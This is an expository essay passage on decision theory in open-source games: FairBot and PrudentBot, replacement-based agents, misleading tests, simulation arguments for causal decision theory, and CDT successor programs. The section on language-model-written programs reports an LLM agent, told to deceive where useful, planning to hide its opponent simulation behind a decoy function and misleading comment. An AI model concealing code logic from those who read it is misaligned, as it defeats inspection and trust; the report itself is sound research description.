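I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

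up to a constant that doesn't depend on x and y. This is the number of bits one saves by describing the two together. If it is well above zero, the principle holds that x and y have a common past, which means that one influenced the other or something else influenced both.

The length of a match is a poor guide to how much information it contains. Suppose two people each write down the first 1,000 binary digits of pi. A short program prints those digits, so the two strings share little information. Both people could easily have thought of pi, though someone who didn't recognise the digits would think they must have conferred.

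The same correction applies to the agent's record. If her moves come from a 300-bit program whose only inputs are game numbers, matching moves over 1,000 games contain roughly 300 bits of shared information, not 1,000. A stranger might have written a program that behaves the same way, and once the record is long enough to identify the program, further matching moves are not evidence against that possibility. Similarly, two species without contact could arrive at the same decision theory. If the theory is simple enough, their agreement no more requires a common past than two people both choosing pi does.

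The principle can't replace the organiser's test, because a duplicate copied from the same file as the agent's program shares a common past with it, and so do the moves of an opponent that reads the agent's code. The measure is also symmetric in x and y, so it doesn't show who copied whom. A third object can help with that. Under the algorithmic Markov condition, an object shares no further information with anything it doesn't affect, given the shortest description of the object's direct causes. If two programmers worked from the same textbook, their programs should have nothing in common beyond what the textbook explains. If the programs also share a long list of odd variable names, they must be connected in some other way.

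An agent could know the full history of the opponent's code and still not know what the opponent does when it faces a different program. There is also no program that can calculate K for every string, and Janzing and Schölkopf say that how much shared information is significant depends on context. They also point out that an encrypted text may look random to every efficient test until someone finds the key, so an agent could fail to recognise her own program if it were encrypted.

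### An opponent that cooperates with everyone

An agent that has its opponent's code can work out how the opponent would behave if the agent's own program were replaced, without actually replacing it. FairBot doesn't do this, so it cooperates even with CooperateBot and gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It adds a second condition, about what the opponent does to DefectBot:

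```
prudent(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(my_source_code) = Cooperate"
    and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = Defect":
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If both systems prove only truths, an opponent that passes PrudentBot's test moves differently against PrudentBot and DefectBot, which is what it means to respond. PrudentBot therefore cooperates only with opponents that respond.

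PrudentBot needs the extra axiom in PA+1 to recognise that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects there because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, so showing that this proof is missing also shows that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 takes it as an axiom. A version of PrudentBot that used PA for both conditions could not cooperate with itself.

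The second condition gains 2 points against CooperateBot but loses 2 against a duplicate:

| Opponent | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 3 |
| **Its own duplicate, working from a printed text** | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, the duplicate ignores the program it actually faces, so it would make the same move against DefectBot and can't pass PrudentBot's test. PrudentBot therefore defects, and the duplicate, following the same instructions, defects too. FairBot needs only a proof that the duplicate cooperates, which it finds by Löb's theorem. Someone who varies the program will say PrudentBot was right to defect, since the duplicate's move was fixed, while someone who varies the output will say the test checked for the wrong thing and both players lost 2 points as a result.

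PrudentBot needs DefectBot or some other third party to distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. An agent without one might base its move only on whether it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. If such an agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. CooperateBot also provably cooperates, so the agent has the same information about both and must treat them alike. Barasz and colleagues prove this for every such agent.

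They use a deliberately silly example to argue against the view that it is a virtue to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, with a small risk of a serious outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates, yet nobody would infect her friends in return. They add that negotiating with the virus might make sense if it could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly.

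### Putting other programs in the agent's place

PrudentBot uses one fixed replacement. *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory*, the third part of the series that began with *Decision Theories*, makes replacement the agent's whole method of choosing. The agent has the opponent's code, and in the first version she does the following:

1. For each move open to her, take a constant program that always makes that move.
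2. Work out what the opponent would do if it faced that program.
3. Calculate the payoff the constant program would get.
4. Make the move of the constant program that does best.

This avoids the $5-and-$10 problem because the agent reasons about simpler programs that actually return each move, and never supposes that her own code returns something it doesn't. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills box B for a program that always one-boxes and leaves it empty for one that always two-boxes, so she one-boxes. Against an unconditional cooperator, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 5, so she defects.

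However, when two agents of this kind meet, both defect. Each works out that the other would defect against a constant cooperator, to get 5, and against a constant defector, to avoid getting 0. So each expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both agents do respond to their opponents, and either would cooperate with one that copied its move, but the test misses this because it uses only constant programs, which never copy.

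The method also fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can analyse constant programs but not the agent's more complicated code. The agent one-boxes because a program that always one-boxes would get the million, but she finds the box empty.

In the second version, the agent checks for this before copying the best constant program. She tries to prove that the opponent's move against *her* gives her at least as much as that program would get. If she can't, she plays an equilibrium strategy of the underlying game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. The check protects her from the weak predictor, but two such agents still defect against each other.

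The third version widens the set of replacements to conditional programs, which deduce the opponent's move and then apply a rule to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are four rules, counting the two that ignore the deduction. Against a second agent of the same kind, if everyone's powers of deduction are strong enough, they do as follows:

| Program in the agent's place | Second agent's move | Payoff to the replacement |
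|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | Defect | 0 |
| **Always defects** | Defect | 1 |
| **Matches the move it deduces** | Cooperate | 3 |
| **Reverses the move it deduces** | Defect | 0 |

The matching program does best, so the agent copies that program's move and cooperates, provided the check succeeds. Each agent's check depends on the other's, and Löb's theorem resolves this circularity as it does for two FairBots. The agent still defects against an unconditional cooperator.

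Each replacement is like an offer of the form "if I deduce that you will do this, I'll do that". The agent finds the best offer the opponent would accept and keeps to it if the check shows that the opponent does too. In games with several possible bargains, two agents may insist on different ones and fail to reach any.

The author warns at the start of the post that the main result is flawed as written, but later found a fix. A footnote by Vladimir Nesov deals with one gap. A proof that the opponent cooperates may exist without the agent finding it, and the agent can't in general tell when there is no proof, so it doesn't know when to give up. It could search only for proofs up to a length known to be sufficient. Otherwise it needs an oracle that no program could supply, or it must search forever in some games and never move.

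A reader also objected that the method requires someone to divide the world into the agent, other agents and "dumb matter" before the problem begins, and doubted that the world divides so cleanly. The agent needs this division to know where to make the replacement. If the rules of the game contain another copy of her program, changing only the code that the opponent receives leaves that copy unchanged. Barasz and colleagues similarly remark, when discussing their virus, that agents in the world don't come with labels.

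The method also differs from TDT when the opponent is a duplicate of the agent. A duplicate working from a printed text makes the same move against all four replacements, so none of them does better than the constant defector. The agent therefore defects, and so does the duplicate. Under TDT, the agent would suppose that her own computation had a different output, and would cooperate.

### How a test can mislead

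Replacing a program changes its text as well as its move, and the opponent may react to the text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself if the copy contains even one added comment. A tester who tried the copy with and without the comment would correctly conclude that CliqueBot responds to the program, but it would be a mistake to infer that CliqueBot responds to the program's move.

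A deterministic program can't return a different move unless its code changes, so no single replacement removes this problem. A tester can instead write each behaviour in several ways. Suppose the opponent cooperates with five differently written cooperators and defects against five differently written defectors. If it were reacting to an irrelevant feature that each program had an even chance of having, its moves would match this pattern about once in 1,000 tests.

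For some opponents, testing one wording of a program is enough. Barasz and colleagues study "modal agents", whose moves depend only on what they can prove about an opponent's moves against them and against simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. As with FairBot, the wording of an opponent's program doesn't affect any modal agent's move, but a tester can rely on this only if it knows that its opponent is a modal agent.

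An opponent can also react to what a program would do in some other game. TrollBot, another of their examples, cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with a constant cooperator and defects against a constant defector, just as the responsive opponent does. An agent using the first version of the 2012 method would compare 3 with 1 and cooperate. But she doesn't cooperate with DefectBot, so TrollBot would find no proof that she does. It would defect, and she would get 0. The check in the second version prevents this because it tests TrollBot's move against her.

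Nor can testing with other programs ever rule out special treatment. For any program A, someone could write an opponent that defects against A and cooperates with all others. It follows that no program does best against every opponent. (Barasz and colleagues don't expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally, though they have no formal version of that reassurance.)

The opponent may also be testing the agent. PrudentBot checks how the agent treats DefectBot, so her policy towards DefectBot matters even if the two never meet. Cooperating with DefectBot loses her PrudentBot's cooperation, and defecting loses her TrollBot's. When two programs each try to deduce the other's move, the deduction may fail, and each must then choose its own move with only the result "Unknown". *Decision Theories* explains that the standard way to defeat a deduction procedure is to build a modified copy of it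 into the program it must analyse, and two testers may end up in that position by accident.

A failed test may therefore show only that the tester cannot detect a response. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBot variants whose cooperation takes stronger and stronger axioms to prove. They claim, without giving the full proof, that any given modal agent that defects against DefectBot will not reach mutual cooperation with any variant beyond some point in the series.

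### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether large language models could predict a program's behaviour from its code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and ran each for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. A model then had to predict from the code alone whether the program had cooperated in all ten rounds. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84.2% when they replaced nearly every name with a meaningless string. The models were evidently using the code's logic and not just its labels.

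Running a program against one constant test program can't show whether it responds to its opponent. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, gets the same label as a program that cooperates unconditionally. A model could score perfectly on this test and still make FairBot's mistake. Measuring whether models can recognise a response would require running each program against a constant defector as well.

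In a second experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs. Each pairing of agents had ten independent runs of ten stages. At each stage, each agent saw the other's program from the previous stage, then wrote a program to play ten rounds. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how much each program used that code, and found that use was highest at the first stage and then fell sharply. But another model, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of the later strategies as unconnected with the opponent's previous program.

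So the agents still responded, but mainly when they rewrote their programs and through the moves they saw during play. The effect of replacing an agent's program would therefore depend on when it was replaced. If someone replaced it just before a game, an opponent that didn't read the new code would make the same first move as before. If someone replaced it one stage earlier, the opponent's author would see the change and could write a different program.

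One of these programs shows that an opponent can contain a model of the agent and still fail to detect that the agent has been replaced. It played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The agent that wrote the program had instructions to deceive where this helped. It noticed that its own opponent followed a simple rule for choosing coins, and planned a program that would simulate the rule one step ahead and hide the simulation with a decoy function and a misleading comment. The finished program has neither, but gives the simulation bland names.

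It also never uses the opponent's current code. Its simulation contains a rule taken from the opponent's previous program, so if a different program were playing, it would still predict the old program's moves. It would react to the new program only through the positions on the board.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code is similar to their own, even if not identical. In ten runs of 20 rounds, two independently written programs cooperated on 342 of 400 moves (85.5%). After rounds in which both cooperated, they cooperated again on 305 of 306 occasions.

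These figures are weak evidence that the programs were responding to similarity. The instructions suggested cooperating at first and falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat when the comparison was inconclusive, and two programs that did only that would always cooperate. The same model also wrote both programs from the same instructions, so their similarity is unsurprising. The experiment did not replace either program with a different one. To test whether similarity mattered, one would pair the original program with a program that has similar code but defects, and separately with one that has very different code but cooperates, and see which it cooperates with in the first round, before it has seen any moves.

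## What causal decision theory makes of being simulated

An opponent may test the agent's program by running it, and the agent may be in that simulated run. So far, CDT has treated the run's result as fixed because the agent's physical move does not cause it. This assumes that she is the real player. If she can't tell whether she is, her current choice could be the result the opponent is waiting to see.

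### The real player or the simulation

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs an exact simulation of the agent and fills box B if the simulation takes only that box. The agent gives equal credence (degree of belief) to being the simulation and to being the real player, and she wants the real player to end up with as much money as possible. Under CDT, she asks what one-boxing causes in each case:

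- if she is the simulation, it puts $1,000,000 in the real player's box
- if she is the real player, it costs her $1,000

The expected gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so she should one-box. Any credence above 1 in 1,001 that she is the simulation would be enough. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from this calculation, which several earlier writers had suggested, including the computer scientist Aaronson in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. He says that the choice affects the box through the simulation, not by causation backwards in time. He finds the idea that free will could influence the simulation's output no more mysterious than the idea that it could influence the output of one's own brain.

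In this argument, a causal decision theorist who might be simulated controls either the prediction or her own act, but not both, and she doesn't know which. An FDT agent instead supposes that her output determines both.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the possibility of being in a simulation gives an agent a reason to one-box only if three conditions hold. First, the predictor must run the agent. If it predicts from her nationality instead, there is no simulation she could be in. Second, the two runs must be indistinguishable from the inside. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose shoes are different colours. A twin who looks at her feet knows which one she is, so under CDT she defects, however alike the twins' reasoning is. Third, the predictor must use the simulation's result, because an agent inside an unused simulation can't affect anything by one-boxing.

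She must also care about the real player's money, because a simulated player who wanted only her own simulated prize would take both boxes. In a version on the website Constructor Theory, the prizes are puppies, and the simulated player opens only one box so that the real player gets as many puppies as possible.

This last condition determines whether a CDT program cooperates with its duplicate. In the tournament of *Decision Theories*, only the original entry's points count. Suppose a program has equal credence in being the original and being its copy. If it is the copy, cooperating earns the original 3 more points when the original cooperates and 4 more when the original defects. If it is the original, cooperating loses it 2 points when the copy cooperates and 1 when the copy defects. On average, then, cooperating is better by half a point if the program expects the other run to cooperate,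 and by 1.5 points if it expects the other run to defect. But if each run maximizes its own points, whether it is the original or the copy, cooperating always lowers its score by 1 or 2 points, so a CDT program defects.

The argument works even when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor shows the simulation two full boxes and fills the real box B only if the simulation leaves the $1,000 behind. If the agent expects to take both boxes, the real player never sees a full box B, so an agent who sees one must be the simulation. She can then cause the predictor to fill the real box B by leaving the $1,000. If she expects to leave it, she is again equally likely to be the simulation or the real player, and leaving it has an expected gain of $499,500.

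### How many runs to count

The right credence is harder to find when the predictor is imperfect. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he fills box B with probability 1/2, whatever the agent would do. On tails, he simulates her and fills box B only if the simulation one-boxes. He is right 75% of the time, so one-boxers average $750,000 and two-boxers $251,000.

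"Halfers" say that the agent learns nothing about the coin by finding herself facing a choice. They give tails a probability of 1/2 and split it equally between the two runs, so her credence in being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" give equal credence to the three positions she could be in (the real player after heads, the real player after tails, and the simulation) because the expected number of runs is the same for each, so her credence in being the simulation is 1/3. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking.

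Under CDT, thirders and halfers both one-box here, but they choose differently if box A holds $400,000 instead of $1,000. One-boxers still average $750,000 and two-boxers now average $650,000, so one-boxing is the better policy. A thirder calculates a gain from one-boxing of 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $66,667, and one-boxes. A halfer calculates 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000, a loss of $50,000, and takes both boxes.

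The thirder's success reflects a general result. As Cooper and colleagues recount, Piccione and Rubinstein showed in 1997 that if things depend on the agent only through exact copies of it, CDT with the thirder's rule always permits the policy that is best in advance. CDT permits a policy if, when the agent expects to follow it at every point, no single act would cause anything better.

### Twins who are not exact copies

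Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends. In their model, other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy through a function F. For example, if she cooperates with probability p, another player cooperates with probability F(p). They define the best policy to choose in advance as EDT would, by conditioning on the policy. This definition matters because if a predictor based its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent would still plan to two-box at any later time.

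Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and she decides on two separate wakings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are the usual ones, except that she gets 2 when both defect. On each waking, Theodora cooperates with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

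She would behave exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then made the majority's move with probability 5/6 and the other move with probability 1/6. Two wakings would involve six simulations, and there is one real Dorothea, so by the thirder's rule Dorothea's credence that she is simulated is 6/7.

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff | Permitted by CDT with these beliefs? |
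|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2.08 | Yes |
| **about 0.36** | 1.68 | Yes |
| **about 0.88** | 2.19 | Yes |
| **1** | 2.08 | No |

If Dorothea has the right beliefs, CDT no longer rules out the best policy, but it doesn't require her to choose that policy over the others, and it also permits the worst one.

Simulations can't produce some kinds of dependence in this way. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the agent mixes her moves equally and 0 when she always defects. If the player only watched some number of simulated moves, it would have to defect whenever all of them were defections. An agent who mixes equally could also produce all defections by chance, so the player couldn't be certain to cooperate with her. Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact simulation model exists only when F can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's moves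 with no negative coefficients.

The results for other functions are weaker. If F is continuous, simulations can approximate it more and more closely, and some of the policies that CDT permits in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the original. If F is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope at every point, the agent can use a simulation model that is accurate only for small departures from the policy she expects to follow. CDT then always permits the best policy.

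The last method, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", uses no simulations. The agent's credence that she is some other player depends on how often that player acts and on a weight, which reflects how strongly that player's behaviour shifts when the agent's policy shifts. In a second version of the twins' game, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, and Theodora cooperates on each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), a square root that no finite number of simulations can produce. The best policy in advance is to always cooperate, which is worth 2.9, compared with 2.1 for always defecting.

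With one suitable set of weights, Dorothea has a credence of 1/6 that she is herself and 5/6 that she is Theodora on one of her wakings. If she is herself, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance of cooperation on both wakings by 0.2, and that cooperation is worth 3 to Dorothea. The expected gain is 5/6 × 0.2 × 3 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates. Cooper and colleagues prove that, if F is differentiable, CDT with this method always permits the best policy.

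When there is no simulation, it is less obvious why Dorothea should believe that she might be Theodora. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves as she does, since behaviour or function may be all that matters. But the method can't separate dependence from coincidence by itself, because the agent has to supply F. A sheet marked "Defect" isn't a problem, because F is constant and imagining herself as the sheet gives her no influence over it. But if she let F include a statistical link between her policy and a gene, she would treat the gene as an EDT agent would. With a real simulation, CDT doesn't need the agent to supply F, because the simulated agent's action causes the predictor's.

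Such beliefs cannot fix every problem. If F can jump, there is a game in which, under every theory of self-location that meets two modest requirements, CDT rejects the single best policy. The theory must have the agent give some credence to being each exact copy of herself that has a chance of existing, and none to being in a situation that her policy makes impossible.

### The program a CDT agent would write at 7 a.m.

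A CDT agent that is sure it is real can still prepare for predictors by changing the program that will face them. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes such an agent at 7 a.m., with Omega due to arrive at 7:30. The agent would pay $100, or even $100,000, for an assistant to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. At 8 a.m., the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away if it unexpectedly got the chance.

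Suppose that at 7 a.m. the CDT agent can write a successor to make all its later decisions. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor one-boxes if Omega examined the successor itself, but two-boxes if Omega examined the original agent and worked out from it what the successor would do. Any program the successor later writes will also use 7 a.m. as the cutoff between these two cases.

Some readers have objected that a CDT agent would leave out this exception. It wants the successor that causes the best results, they say, and a successor that always one-boxes would win the million from both kinds of predictor. To check this, let p be the agent's probability at 7 a.m. that box B is full, if Omega has already made its prediction from the earlier code. The agent's expected payoffs are:

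| Successor | Omega will examine the successor | Omega examined the earlier agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary CDT** | $1,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| **Always one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| **One-boxes, with the exception** | $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The exception gains $1,000 in the second column for every value of p and loses nothing in the first. A CDT agent will therefore include the exception unless the agent is sure it will never meet a predictor of the second kind, or writing the exception costs more than its expected gain.

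The objectors are right that the CDT agent ends up poorer. If Omega is accurate, it foresees the exception and leaves box B empty, so the CDT agent's successor collects $1,000. An agent that was always going to write an unconditional one-boxer collects $1,000,000. But Omega examined two different agents, and the examination is already over at 7 a.m. One objector conceded that he had assumed Omega would revise its prediction once the successor existed.

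In another version of the objection, the agent can only choose a ready-made decision theory and can't adjust it for particular cases. If the choice is between the first two rows, the unconditional one-boxer gains $999,000 in the first column and loses $1,000 in the second. A CDT agent will choose the one-boxer if the chance that Omega will examine the successor is above 1 in 1,000. Whether the exception appears therefore depends partly on how finely the agent can edit its code.

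### A snapshot taken before the rewriting

The successor treats another party's decision as fixed unless it causally depends on the physical event of the rewriting. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that a prediction made after 7 a.m. doesn't necessarily meet this condition. If someone decides at 7:01 but is too far away for any signal to have arrived, the rewriting can't affect their decision, so the successor treats it as fixed.

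Nesov then described a stranger case. Other agents take a snapshot of the CDT agent just before it rewrites itself, and from this they can predict everything its successor will do. Some of them respond to what the successor actually does, and others respond to what they predicted from the snapshot. The successor will treat the two groups differently, although they have identical information about it.

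For example, suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma both kinds of opponent cooperate if they conclude that the successor will cooperate with them, and that their conclusions are always right.

- An opponent that reads the successor's code will cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. By writing a cooperator, the CDT agent causes a payoff of 3 instead of 1.
- An opponent that relies on the snapshot has a move that nothing after 7 a.m. can change. By writing a defector, the agent gets 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0.

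So the successor cooperates with the first opponent and defects against the second. The second opponent has foreseen this, and both players get 1.

The difference can be hard to detect. An opponent might infer the successor's move from the snapshot and then check it against the successor's code. The opponent's move depends on the rewriting only if finding a discrepancy would change it, and the opponent never finds one because its inferences are always right. So the successor has to know how the opponent would react to a discrepancy that never occurs. Nesov offered the snapshot case as a guess, based on an intuitive picture of what matters in CDT. The writer whose wording he was correcting agreed that it seemed valid informally but said that nobody really understood the effect yet.

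The agent may also leave out the exception if the opponent runs the snapshot. To learn what the successor is like, the opponent has to run the old agent past 7 a.m., when it decides what to write. An agent making that decision might therefore be the simulated one. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with credence 1/2 that it is simulated expects to gain $500,000 and lose $500 by writing a successor that one-boxes unconditionally, so it leaves out the exception. It still includes the exception if the predictor reasons about the old code without running it, or if the agent has some way of knowing it is real.

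### Is the dividing line arbitrary?

Critics say that nobody would design the successor's rule from scratch. *Son of CDT* says that the time when the successor was written has "magical significance" to it. One critic imagines someone who adopts the rule on her 20th birthday. She will coordinate her vote with friends whose thinking converged with hers in the summer after the birthday, but not in the summer before. The critic sees no principled reason for the difference.

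By Nesov's standard, the example overstates how much the later summer changes. Those friends count only to the extent that her new way of deciding influenced theirs. If she and a stranger separately read the same book after her birthday and came to reason alike, her adoption of the rule did not affect the stranger, so she will treat the stranger's vote as fixed. The successor therefore ignores much recent likeness as well as old likeness, which makes the rule more consistent but no more attractive to someone who thinks likeness should count.

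Critics also say that the rule can cost the successor money. In a problem from Soares and Fallenstein called Retro Blackmail, a researcher obtains an agent's source code and considers releasing a virus to extort a payment. The agent can rewrite itself after he has the code but before he decides, and he allows for this when predicting whether it will pay. A CDT agent sees no benefit in becoming a program that refuses to pay, because rewriting itself can't alter the code he is studying. It also sees a risk, since a program that refuses will suffer the damage if he releases the virus anyway. So its successor pays as well, and the researcher can predict that.

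Demski writes in *Understanding Trust* that a decision theory is "in some sense inconsistent" if it recommends switching to a different one, as CDT does in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can reply that a standard for judging choices need not also be a procedure for making them. For example, someone may believe that the right act is the one that does the most good and still advise people not to calculate the good of every act. Schwarz accepts that an agent should commit to one-boxing in advance if she can. But he says that committing turns her future self into an automaton that carries out a plan, so we can't infer from it what someone who still has a decision to make should decide.

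The philosopher James Joyce, whom Arbital quotes, makes a similar point through a two-boxer named Rachel. She can wish to be the type who refuses the $1,000, because that type gets better options, and still think such people choose badly. Arbital answers that Rachel's algorithm is deciding at that moment which type she is, and that she is powerless over her type only in the sense that she leaves its consequences out of her calculation. Arbital also borrows Drescher's observation that you settle, by raising a hand today, whether the universe of a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to your raising it.

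A causal theorist can reply that the line is not arbitrary, because CDT always counts what an act causes, and the date matters only because the effects of writing a successor begin then. But this means that the line moves with the agent's first opportunity to rewrite itself. Suppose Omega examines the code at 6:59. A CDT agent that gets its first chance at 7:00 writes a successor that takes both boxes, though it would have written one that leaves the $1,000 behind if the chance had come at 6:58.
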